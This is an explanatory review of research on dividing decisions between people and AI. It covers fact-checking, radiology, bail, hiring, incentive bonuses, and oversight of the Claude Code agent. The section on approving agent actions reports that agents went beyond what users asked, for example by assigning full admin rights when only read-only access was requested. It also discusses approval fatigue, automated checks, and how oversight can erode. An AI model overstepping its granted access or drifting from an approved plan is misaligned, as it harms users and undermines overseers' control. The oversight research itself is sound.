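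People also worked less when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on statements it rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 0.5. But *V* was still approximately convex, so the best plan was to show people the AI's exact assessment of every statement they received.

Agarwal and colleagues used the curve to predict how well several other designs would work, and tested them on 2,000 new people in September 2024. Each person judged eight statements under each of five designs, in random order. The researchers had fixed the designs in advance. Their public registration, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), includes an amendment for the second stage dated 30 August.

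| The AI decides alone | What people see for the rest | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy in stage two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 and above 0.69 | The exact assessment | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Up to 0.39 and from 0.68 | Only that 57% of these statements are true | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| Nothing | The exact assessment | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Nothing | One of three levels: 0.24, 0.57 or 0.81 | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| Nothing | Only that 65% of all statements are true | 67.3% | 68.9% |
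| Everything | – | 73.3% | – |

The third row repeats the first stage with new people, so its "prediction" is simply the earlier result.

Selective automation raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points over letting people decide everything with the AI's help, and by 1.6 points over full automation. It also cut the time people spent per statement from 45 seconds to about 20, averaged over all statements, including the automated ones.

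Once the AI had decided the statements it was confident about, showing people its assessments of the others added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. This makes sense, because an assessment between 0.33 and 0.69 gives people little information. Hiding the assessments also reduced the average time to 16 seconds, partly because this design automates slightly more. An organisation that can automate may not need to build a way to show people AI advice.

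The AI's advice helps much more when people have to decide every case. Accuracy was 3.5 points higher when people saw the AI's exact assessment than when they didn't, and showing them one of three levels worked as well as showing the exact number. A lender could therefore show its officers a red, yellow or green light and lose very little accuracy.

### How good were the predictions?

All the predictions were within 1.6 points of the results. This is less impressive than it looks for the two designs with automation, because the AI decided more than half of the statements. People judged only the rest, and the researchers added in the AI's known accuracy on its share. Any error in predicting people's accuracy therefore shrank by more than half in the total.

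The three-level design was a harder test. When a person saw 0.24, the AI's actual rating could have been anywhere from 0 to 0.40. The first-stage curve predicted accuracy of 73% at the lowest level and 79% at the highest, and people scored 73% and 78%. Methods that treat people's accuracy as fixed would have predicted 61% and 74%, which were people's unaided scores on the same statements.

The method's predictions were least accurate for people who saw no assessments. These people did better than predicted, so the AI's help added 3.5 points instead of the expected 6.2. This is probably because statements the AI is confident about are also somewhat easier for people. A person who knows only that 65% of statements are true still gets a mixture of easy and hard ones, unlike someone given only statements rated 0.65. The assumption behind *V* is therefore not exactly true, and a joint test of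 all the first-stage predictions gives a p-value of 0.01. The error does not undermine the main recommendation, because it concerns what happens when the organisation hides information, and hiding it still made people less accurate.

Two possible improvements made little difference. The first is to ask people for their own probabilities and use a formula to combine them with the AI's. The best such formula Agarwal and colleagues calculated was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% for selective automation. Giving each case to either the person or the AI therefore lost a negligible amount of information here, whereas that loss matters a lot in the example from *To Ask or Not to Ask*.

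The second is to exaggerate the AI's confidence so that people follow it more. A designer who assumed people would take the numbers at face value would report certainty whenever the AI's assessment was at least 0.75 or at most 0.32, and would expect 74.7% accuracy. Once people learned what the exaggerated numbers meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for honest disclosure. These figures are calculations, because nobody tested the exaggerated numbers on participants.

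### What a better AI leaves for people to do

The best split depends on the AI, and GPT-4o is now old. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. Instead of recruiting new participants, they collected Sol's assessments of 5,000 statements from the same database and combined these with the curve they had estimated in 2024.

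| AI | AI decides everything | People decide everything, with its assessments | Best split | Share sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no web access | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no web access | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With GPT-4o, giving people the final say on every statement raised accuracy slightly. With Sol and web access, it would lower accuracy by 3.4 points because people would overrule too many correct answers. The best split would still send people 139 of every 1,000 statements, and they would get three or four more of those right than Sol would have. The gain is small because most of those statements lie near the edges of the range from 0.33 to 0.69, where people are hardly better than the AI. Judging them would take almost two hours at the first-stage average of 47 seconds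 per statement. A newspaper might pay for this if a single error could lead to a lawsuit, but a website checking millions of posts probably wouldn't.

The calculation assumes that people would respond to an assessment from Sol just as they did to the same number from GPT-4o. There is good reason to doubt this when Sol has web access. In 2024, people said they had used outside sources for 64% of the statements, while GPT-4o could not look anything up. Some of people's advantage on uncertain statements must have come from searching. Sol can search the same Wikipedia pages, so a statement that is still uncertain after Sol's search may well be uncertain to a person with a search engine too. If both had exactly the same information, people shown 0.5 would be right 50% of the time, not 62%. The gain from sending people the uncertain statements may therefore be even smaller than calculated.

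However, the participants were members of the public who spent less than a minute on each statement. Professional fact-checkers with more time might do considerably better, and an organisation that employs them would need to measure its own curve. People may also have become better or worse at using AI since 2024.

Some of the database's labels are also doubtful. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the database and found that 12 had wrong or ambiguous labels. If that share holds for all its apparent errors, Sol's real error rate is between 5% and 6%, not 13.6%, though with only 20 statements checked, anything from about 3% to 9% is plausible. In an earlier check of 50 random statements, the researchers had disagreed with three labels and found too little evidence to judge three more. The labels are reliable enough to show that people err on a quarter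 of statements, but not to measure a much better AI's accuracy to within a few percentage points.

Wrong labels counted against people in 2024 too, so correcting them would raise both sides' scores. If the mistakes are random, the more accurate side would gain more, and letting people decide everything would lower accuracy by more than 3.4 points.

How the researchers measured the AI's confidence also matters. With GPT-4o, they used the probabilities of its next words. They could not easily get these for Sol, so they asked it to state a probability, and its answers often looked rounded. When they asked GPT-4o to state a probability too, its accuracy fell from 73.3% to 67.5%, hardly better than calling every statement true. A lender with a good AI could still divide its cases badly if it measures the AI's confidence poorly.

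### Why lay people and radiologists misuse AI in different ways

Professionals may respond to AI differently from the public. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first released in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists diagnose past patients from chest X-rays. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. The researchers scored the answers against the average judgement of five experienced specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test.

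The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The radiologists did take the predictions into account, since their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's. Their diagnoses improved when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, but got worse when its prediction was uncertain. The clinical history also helped them, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

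The study found that the radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's prediction. On a scale where 1 is the correct weight, they gave 0.88 to their own reading and 0.26 to the prediction. They also made the double-counting mistake that Amin and colleagues model, treating the prediction as independent evidence although it came from the same X-ray they had just looked at.

Double-counting can push a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition, the AI gives this patient a 30% chance, and the radiologist has seen a shadow on the X-ray and thinks 50%. She treats the AI's 30% as a warning because it is three times the usual rate, so she raises her estimate. But the AI's prediction probably already reflects the same shadow, and it is lower than hers, which is a reason to lower her estimate. In 22.5% of the assessments, the AI's prediction taken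 alone pointed in the opposite direction from what it added to the radiologist's own reading.

Because of these mistakes, radiologists rarely see the AI's predictions under the best plan. For airspace opacity, one of the two main findings the researchers analysed, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100 and a radiologist costs $10 per patient. If a missed diagnosis is expensive enough, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should work without the AI. The AI was an academic model from 2019 that read only the image, so these shares are out of date. Radiologists may make the same mistakes with newer models, since they are prone to double-count evidence when any AI reads the same X-ray they do.

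Both experiments support letting the AI decide alone when it is confident and leaving the other cases to people. Their results differ on whether people should see the AI's assessment in those uncertain cases. The assessment barely helped the fact-checkers but did them no harm, whereas it made the radiologists perform worse.

The fact-checkers' main mistake was overconfidence. Of the statements they rated as certainly true, 16% were false, and of those they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that perfect use of the available information would have raised their accuracy by 2.2 points. Correcting only their overconfidence would have raised it by 1.7 points, and correcting only their neglect of the AI by 0.1. When the researchers fitted the same simple model to the fact-checkers and the radiologists, the fact-checkers gave a weight of 1.6 to their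 own information and 0.8 to the AI's. The radiologists gave a weight close to 1 to their own information and far below 1 to the AI's.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. That is plausible, but the two groups also had different tasks and AI systems, so expertise may not be the cause. Self-knowledge seems to matter among radiologists too. In a 2026 reanalysis of the radiology data, Daniel Martin found that those who judged their own ability more accurately gained more from the AI.

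The two mistakes need different remedies. Teaching the fact-checkers how accurate the AI is would help little, because they already weigh it almost correctly. They would probably gain more from seeing how often they had been wrong when they felt certain. The radiologists need to trust the AI more, but they also need to work out which part of its prediction is new to them, and they can't do that from a single percentage on a screen.

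## Do people with the final say actually improve the decisions?

A loan officer who can overrule an AI may correct its mistakes, but she may also change its right answers to wrong ones. Suppose the AI alone would be right in 85 of 100 cases and the officer alone in 75. If she corrects 5 of the AI's mistakes and overrules 10 of its right answers, 80 decisions come out right, which is 5 more than she would get right alone but 5 fewer than the AI would. Studies make both comparisons, and the two often lead to opposite conclusions.

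### Early evidence from hiring and bail

The first large workplace studies looked at scoring systems much simpler than today's AI. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that recruited for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whoever they preferred. The data cover 445 managers and about 91,000 people hired after the test was introduced.

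Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager passed over a green applicant for a yellow one, or a green or yellow applicant for a red one. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people whose time in the job was 6–7% shorter. If managers made exceptions only because they had learned something useful in the interview, those who made the most should have hired better workers. Shorter stays are expensive because the median worker stays 99 days and spends the first weeks in paid training.

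The test was still useful to firms that let managers overrule it. It lengthened employees' stays by about 26% at locations where managers overruled it at an average rate, but by only about 9% where that rate was one standard deviation higher.

The firms recorded hires but not job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases in which every green applicant had turned the job down. To get around this, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired before them, but only 4% longer than the yellows, a difference that could be chance. Managers might also have been picking faster workers who left sooner, but data from the six firms that measured output per hour showed no sign of this.

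Judges did no better in the bail courts of a large city in the eastern United States. An algorithm scored each defendant on factors such as age and past convictions, then recommended release or detention before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) analysed 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations, including more than half of those to detain.

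A judge who releases more people will see more of them miss court or commit crimes, even if she predicts risk perfectly. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They also had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Judges received cases almost at random within a shift, so the researchers could use the results of judges who had released more of the same kind of defendant.

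Overrides increased misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. It is hard to defend the majority on the grounds that they had other goals, because the law required them to consider only the risk of misconduct.

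### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* varied the quality of the AI, whereas everyone in the hiring and bail studies worked with the same system. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, and told them to choose candidates only on mathematical ability. He knew the right answers because he built the applications from an international survey that had tested adults' skills. One group had no AI, and the others had AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was, practised with feedback, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

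| AI's own accuracy | How often recruiters followed it | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 19 |

(The figures for the groups with AI adjust for differences between the recruiters.)

Dell'Acqua concludes that good AI makes people "fall asleep at the wheel", and that a company may do better with a worse one. Recruiters with the 85% AI did spend 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% AI, which supports part of this conclusion. But they spent about as long as recruiters with no AI, so the experiment is stronger evidence that a weak AI makes people work harder than that a good one makes them lazy. The one-point difference in accuracy between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). On a second measure, which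 also counted how confident recruiters were in each answer, the weaker AI's advantage was of borderline statistical significance.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson. The better AI would have scored 85% if the recruiters had never overridden it, so they intervened too much. Out of 100 applications, recruiters with this AI overrode it on about 26 and finished with 74 right answers. The figures in the table imply that they corrected 7 or 8 of its 15 mistakes and reversed 18 or 19 of its correct recommendations. Even recruiters who knew that their AI was almost always right overrode it 15% of the time. An employer in this position would gain far more by preventing overrides than by buying a worse AI.

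Collins also noticed that the recruiters' instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. Recruiters with the better AI read that it had made "a few mistakes" and that the company was "very pleased" with it, while those with the weaker AI read that it had made "some mistakes" and that the company was "pleased". Either the accuracy figures or the wording could have changed how hard the recruiters worked.

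### A hundred experiments together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the human–AI systems. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

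That average combines two opposite results. When people alone were better than the AI alone, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI alone was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues cite researchers who used the same screen and the same pool of participants for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. In identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

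AI has improved a great deal since 2023, so many tasks that once resembled the bird example probably now resemble the hotel review example. The fact-checking results in the previous section moved in this direction between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The pooled results vary greatly between experiments, and most of the tasks required a choice from a fixed list. For open-ended work such as writing, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, but with only 34 results this gain could be due to chance. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, as in selective automation, so they provide little evidence about that approach.

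### Approving the actions of an AI agent

A person who supervises an AI agent makes many more decisions than a judge or recruiter. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer, and until recently it asked permission first by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests and described *approval fatigue*, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the acceptance rate at 97%.

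Most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve those, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not run.

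Testers refused only 143 of 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. An automated check, in which another AI model reviews each action before it happens, blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The check blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and let through 6 that they had refused.

Using the testers as a second line of defence would have added little. The check missed 116 dangerous commands and the testers caught 6 of them, so using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The gain was small because the testers mostly noticed the same dangers as the check.

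Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The drop looks like fatigue, but it could also reflect differences between the testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and ran this study while preparing to replace manual approval with the automated check, which also lets the agent work longer without stopping. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so they might have read less carefully than a developer whose company's customer records are on the machine. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual. The true figure could differ considerably from 13.6%, but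 it would have to differ by a factor of more than six for people to match the check.

The 89% probably also overstates how well the check works, because the commands were clearly dangerous. Anthropic's earlier account reports a test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. In these misses, it usually identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic said then that the check was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and in August it still advised people to review important changes to live systems themselves.

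Evidence from real use is consistent with the experiment but weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated check. But users chose their own settings, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk in an ordinary session.

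According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point given up some or all of their veto, by turning off Claude Code's permission requests altogether or telling it to stop asking about a type of command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off. A company that relies on its employees to approve each step may not know that they have turned the requests off.

### Commands and plans

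The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them for a whole task, compared with 3% of its individual requests.

Part of the explanation must be that plans more often deserve rejection. A request to list the files in a folder can hardly be wrong, but a plan can easily be based on a misunderstanding of what the user wants. People may also reject a plan just to get a better one, so the 39% doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous plan, though it does show that they are reading. Users see a plan once, before the work starts, and can judge it against their own goals, which they know better than anyone. They have no special advantage in answering technical questions, such as whether a particular command will delete a database.

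This suggests giving people a veto over plans and leaving most individual actions to an automated check. For the baker's loan, the officer could approve the amount, term and security, and software could check that each document and payment matched what she had approved. She would review an individual step only if it were both important and hard to reverse, such as paying out the money.

A veto over plans works only if the agent does what the plan says. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers put a lot of effort into planning. They worked out the solution's structure with the agent, divided large tasks into small ones they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the central piece of code themselves.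 But they rarely watched the agent work. Afterwards, many treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, and judged the result partly by how good the plan had looked.

That trust was risky, and the developers had reason to know it. One described agents that made an important technical decision in one part of a project, forgot it hours later and decided differently in another part. Anthropic reports that one of its staff asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Any reviewer would have approved "set up read-only billing access" as a plan. An automated check caught the mismatch because it compared the action with the request.

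Seventeen interviews, mostly at one company, can't establish how common these habits are, but they do show that a company still needs another way to check an agent's individual actions if people veto only its plan. The company should also tell the person who approved the plan when the agent departs from it.

### Who chooses the options

An AI can also gain influence before anyone can veto anything. Park (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that a system that proposes the options and describes their trade-offs can acquire real authority even when managers still have to sign off. Aghion and Tirole traced real authority to information, and a list of options is a particularly influential kind of information.

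Suppose the AI puts the baker's risk of default at 20% and offers the officer two options: lend the full amount or refuse. With the earlier figures of 10,000 gained and 50,000 lost, lending would lose 2,000 on average, so she refuses. But the lender could also have made a smaller loan secured on the ovens, which would earn 4,000 if the baker repaid and lose 8,000 if she didn't, for an average gain of 1,600. The officer chose the better of her two options, but the lender missed the best one because the AI didn't offer it.

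The records wouldn't reveal this problem, because the officer agreed with the AI and an audit would confirm that refusing was better than lending the full amount. The hiring and bail studies couldn't have detected it either, because they examine choices between fixed options. A low rate of overrides may mean that the AI is usually right, that people have stopped checking its recommendations, or that the AI never showed them an option they would have preferred.

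The lender can tell the AI to offer more options, but this may not be enough if the lender buys the AI from another company. Park gave language models 20 business scenarios, each with two defensible choices, and tested whether a change of circumstances, such as a crisis or pressure from competitors, would reverse their recommendations. He compared versions of Meta's Llama model before and after *alignment*, the training that fits a model to values such as honesty and avoiding harm. The aligned version was much less able to change its recommendation, and leading commercial models were at least as rigid. Vendors sometimes intend this rigidity, for example when the alternative is dishonest. But the customer can adjust only its own instructions and procedures, so the AI may never offer some of the options the customer would like to consider.

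People can keep more real authority by forming their own view before they see the AI's. Several developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed told the agent which approach to take when they knew more than one was possible. A loan officer could write down what she would offer the baker before opening the AI's proposal. This takes time, and the lender would lose much of the AI's benefit by requiring it for every application.

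### Does overseeing an AI make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that human oversight, as companies currently arrange it, undermines itself. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and its user has to get work done while guarding against its mistakes. People who must approve one thing after another fall back on quick impressions. They also lose the skills they need to judge the agent's work, because they no longer do that work themselves. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, observing that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is for the rare occasion when it fails.

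Mitchell and colleagues describe another danger, specific to AI that learns from its users. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success when training the next version, and tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. The agent then becomes harder to oversee, even though no one intended it. Similarly, an agent that learns from rejected plans may get better at writing plans that people accept without necessarily getting better at following them.

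This is a position paper with no new experiment, and some of its claims have better support than others. The evidence for fatigue is fairly good and includes the falling refusal rate among Anthropic's testers, though fatigue within a session may disappear after a break. Lasting loss of skill is a more serious problem, but there is less direct evidence for it. The trial of software developers described earlier tested people who were learning a skill, so it doesn't show whether experts lose theirs. Dhanorkar and colleagues heard from developers who felt distant from code they hadn't written, including one who needed a long time just to change a font size. That may reflect unfamiliar code more than lost ability. Mitchell and colleagues themselves call the training problem a potential one.

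They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a long, fast-moving task. Claude Code users have adapted, in a sense, by turning off the permission requests.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to another objection, that better explanations and activity logs will solve the problem. They argue that people seldom study explanations closely, and that explanations can be wrong or make people trust the AI too much. In the pooled experiments, explanations did not improve results on average, which gives this argument some support.

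Their remedies concern working conditions as well as software. They recommend that employers have people regularly do some of the work without AI, rotate them between tasks, and make sure that reviewers don't benefit from approving the AI's work. Software should group related actions so that people can review them together, and leave routine properties to automated checks. Employers can also plant known errors to see whether reviewers still catch them. Few of these measures have been tested on people supervising AI agents, and working without AI makes some decisions less accurate. A lender might accept that loss on one application in ten to keep its officers competent for the rest, but this makes sense only if it expects to need their judgement.

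### Overrides that carry information

The best reason to expect to need people with the final say is that some of them know things the AI doesn't. The clearest example is the 10% of bail judges who beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. To find out what made them better, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted each group's release decisions from the facts the original algorithm used. The successful judges did better than the predicted versions of their decisions, so they were probably making good use of other information. The unsuccessful judges did worse than the predicted versions of theirs, which means that whatever they added to those facts was mostly noise.

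In a survey, the successful judges reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, and the others to demographic factors such as race. The unsuccessful judges also overreacted to recent events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.

The judges had limited additional information. They usually decided from a written report before speaking to the defendant, and the hearing typically lasted less than five minutes. Much of what the successful judges used was therefore in the report, but the points-based algorithm didn't use it. A modern language model could read the whole report, which might remove some of the judges' advantage. A loan officer who has talked to the baker for half an hour is in a stronger position than the judges,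 because what she heard is not in any file until she writes it down.

An organisation could reserve the power to override for people who use it well, but it would struggle to identify them in advance. The successful judges resembled the others in age, politics and experience, though fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. Their results set them apart, over an average of about 600 cases per judge. A lender that assessed its staff by results would have to wait months or years for enough loans to be repaid or to default.

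In the meantime, it can ask for the reason behind each override, as the Zhejiang lender does for every decision. A specific reason such as "Her son will help with the interest" is much more useful than "She seemed unreliable", because the lender can check it, compare it with later repayments and eventually give it to the AI.

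## Can bonuses stop people from accepting wrong AI advice?

An officer who accepts the AI's recommendations without checking them may be responding sensibly to how she is paid. Checking takes effort, and she earns the same for a correct decision whether she worked it out herself or copied the AI.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, turn this into a formula. Suppose a person earns γ for a correct decision and loses β for a wrong one. The AI is right with probability *a*. If she works out her own answer, she is right with probability *h*, but the effort costs her λ. Her two choices are worth:

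- Accept the AI's answer: *a*γ − (1 − *a*)β
- Solve the case herself: *h*γ − (1 − *h*)β − λ

Accepting is at least as good for her when

*a* ≥ *h* − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose she earns 6 pence for each correct answer, pays no penalty for a wrong one, and would give up 1 penny to avoid the effort of solving the problem herself. If she would be right 80% of the time, she accepts advice from any AI that is right more than about 63% of the time. With an AI that is right 64% of the time, accepting earns her 3.84 pence on average. Solving earns her 4.80 pence, but is worth only 3.80 to her after subtracting 1 penny for the effort. She therefore accepts, and accuracy falls from 80% to 64%, even though she knows exactly how accurate she and the AI are. Following the AI when one's own judgement would have been better is called *overreliance*.

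Her choice may not be wasteful. If a correct answer were also worth only 6 pence to her employer, the additional 16 percentage points of accuracy would be worth 0.96 pence, which wouldn't make up for the extra effort. But a lender that loses 50,000 on a bad loan would want her to check, so moral hazard is a problem again.

The employer can shrink the gap by raising the stakes. With a penalty of 6 pence for each wrong answer, she would accept the AI only if it were right at least 72% of the time. Alternatively, the employer can pay a bonus θ when she solves a case herself and gets it right. She then accepts when

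*a* ≥ *h* + (θ*h* − λ)/(γ + β)

The last term disappears when θ = λ/*h*, so the right bonus is her effort cost divided by her own accuracy. In the example this is 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 pence, which is more than the penny of effort because she collects the bonus only when she is right. Too large a bonus causes the opposite mistake, *underreliance*, which means ignoring the AI when it would have been right. With a bonus of 3 pence, solving would earn her 0.8 × 9 − 1 = 6.2 pence on average, so she would turn down even a perfect AI, which would earn her only 6.

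### Three ways to pay for the same work

Holstein and colleagues tested such bonuses on 180 people recruited online, 60 under each pay scheme. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or classified the photograph themselves on a separate screen that didn't show the AI's answer. The researchers picked ten photographs that the AI classified better than people, ten that people classified better, and ten that both classified about equally well.

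One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus a *static bonus* of 3 pence for any image they solved correctly themselves. The third also earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus a *targeted bonus* of 6 pence, available only on the 15 images where the AI's confidence was below 50%. Under each scheme, participants could earn up to £1.80 on top of a fixed £1.

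| | No bonus | Static bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Images completed, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

Both bonuses made people accept the AI's answer far less often. The static bonus did not improve accuracy, apparently because many people pressed the button to solve the image and then entered the answer the AI had just shown them. The 45.4% in the last row overstates this copying, since it includes people who reached the same answer as the AI on their own. But some participants admitted that they chose to solve images just to collect the bonus.

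### Why the static bonus misfired

The formula allows for only two choices, but people can also copy the AI's answer, which earns the bonus whenever the AI is right and takes almost no effort. Once people can copy, their incentive to think depends on the total they earn for a correct answer after choosing to solve. Under the static scheme, this total was 3 + 3 = 6 pence, the same as in the group without a bonus. The static bonus therefore gave people a reason to press a different button but no additional reason to think.

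The targeted bonus did change the reward for thinking. A correct answer was worth 9 pence on images where the AI was unsure and 3 pence on the rest. For the person in the earlier example, who is right 80% of the time at a cost of 1 penny, the AI accuracy at which she stops thinking for herself rises from 63% to 69% on images with the bonus and falls to 47% on those without it, which is roughly what an employer would want. People still copied the AI under this scheme, but less, and they had no reason to stop copying on images without a bonus.

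The results for the ten images on which people did better than the AI fit this explanation. The AI got these images wrong, so copying its answer earned nothing. People with the static bonus openly accepted fewer of these wrong answers than people without a bonus (15% against 22%), but they were no more accurate (48% against 50%). People with the targeted bonus accepted 13% and were right 57% of the time.

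The static bonus was also too large. Holstein and colleagues had assumed that solving an image would take 20 seconds, so someone who solved everything would finish only 15 images. With both sides right half the time, always solving and always accepting would then have earned the same 45 pence. But people with the static bonus chose to solve 87% of their images and still completed 27, at about 11 seconds each. Whether they were copying or just fast, they needed less effort than the researchers had assumed when setting the bonus. A lender would also struggle to set the right bonus, because the effort a file takes differs between officers and between files.

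Having officers write down their own answer before they see the AI's would also prevent copying. A lender could limit both this step and the bonus to applications where the AI's confidence is low.

### The gain in accuracy may be chance

Holstein and colleagues report that the targeted bonus significantly improved accuracy, with a *t* statistic of 5.04. This statistic is a difference divided by its margin of uncertainty, and chance rarely produces values above about 2. But the improvement was only one percentage point, or 0.087 standard deviations. For two groups of *n* people each, *t* is approximately the difference in standard deviations multiplied by √(*n*/2). With 60 people per group, that gives 0.087 × √30 ≈ 0.5, about a tenth of the reported value. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than half the time.

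The weights described in the paper's appendix may explain the published *t* of 5. Because some people completed more images than others, the analysis gives each person a weight of *n*/(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *n* is now the number of images they completed and *p* is the share they got right. Someone who completed 25 images and got 64% right has a weight of about 110, so 60 such people have a total weight of about 6,600. If the software treated that total as the number of people, *t* would be 0.087 × √3,300 ≈ 5.0.

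The same correction weakens the paper's most interesting result, the gain of 7 percentage points on images where people were better than the AI. That gain was 0.25 standard deviations, which gives a *t* of about 1.4, so chance could easily explain it. Chance could also easily explain the small loss of accuracy under the static bonus.

Reliance still fell with both bonuses, by 1.6 standard deviations with the static one and 1.3 with the targeted one (*t* values of about 9 and 7). The size of the fall is less certain, because the weighting gives more influence to people with extreme results, such as those who never accepted the AI's answer. In a simple average over the three types of image, reliance was 48% without a bonus, 21% with the static bonus and 33% with the targeted one. These falls are smaller than those in the table, but still large.

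The targeted bonus may also have had drawbacks. People under it reported a higher mental workload and completed fewer images. Multiplying accuracy by images completed gives about 15.4 correct answers per person, compared with 16.3 without a bonus. An employer with a long queue of cases might therefore prefer to offer no bonus.

### Do higher stakes work better?

Raising the pay for correct answers doesn't reward copying the way a bonus for independent work does, because the person earns the same however she reached the answer. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) describes an experiment in which 114 people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze they solved correctly with an AI's help. People followed wrong advice less often at the higher rate, as the formula predicts.

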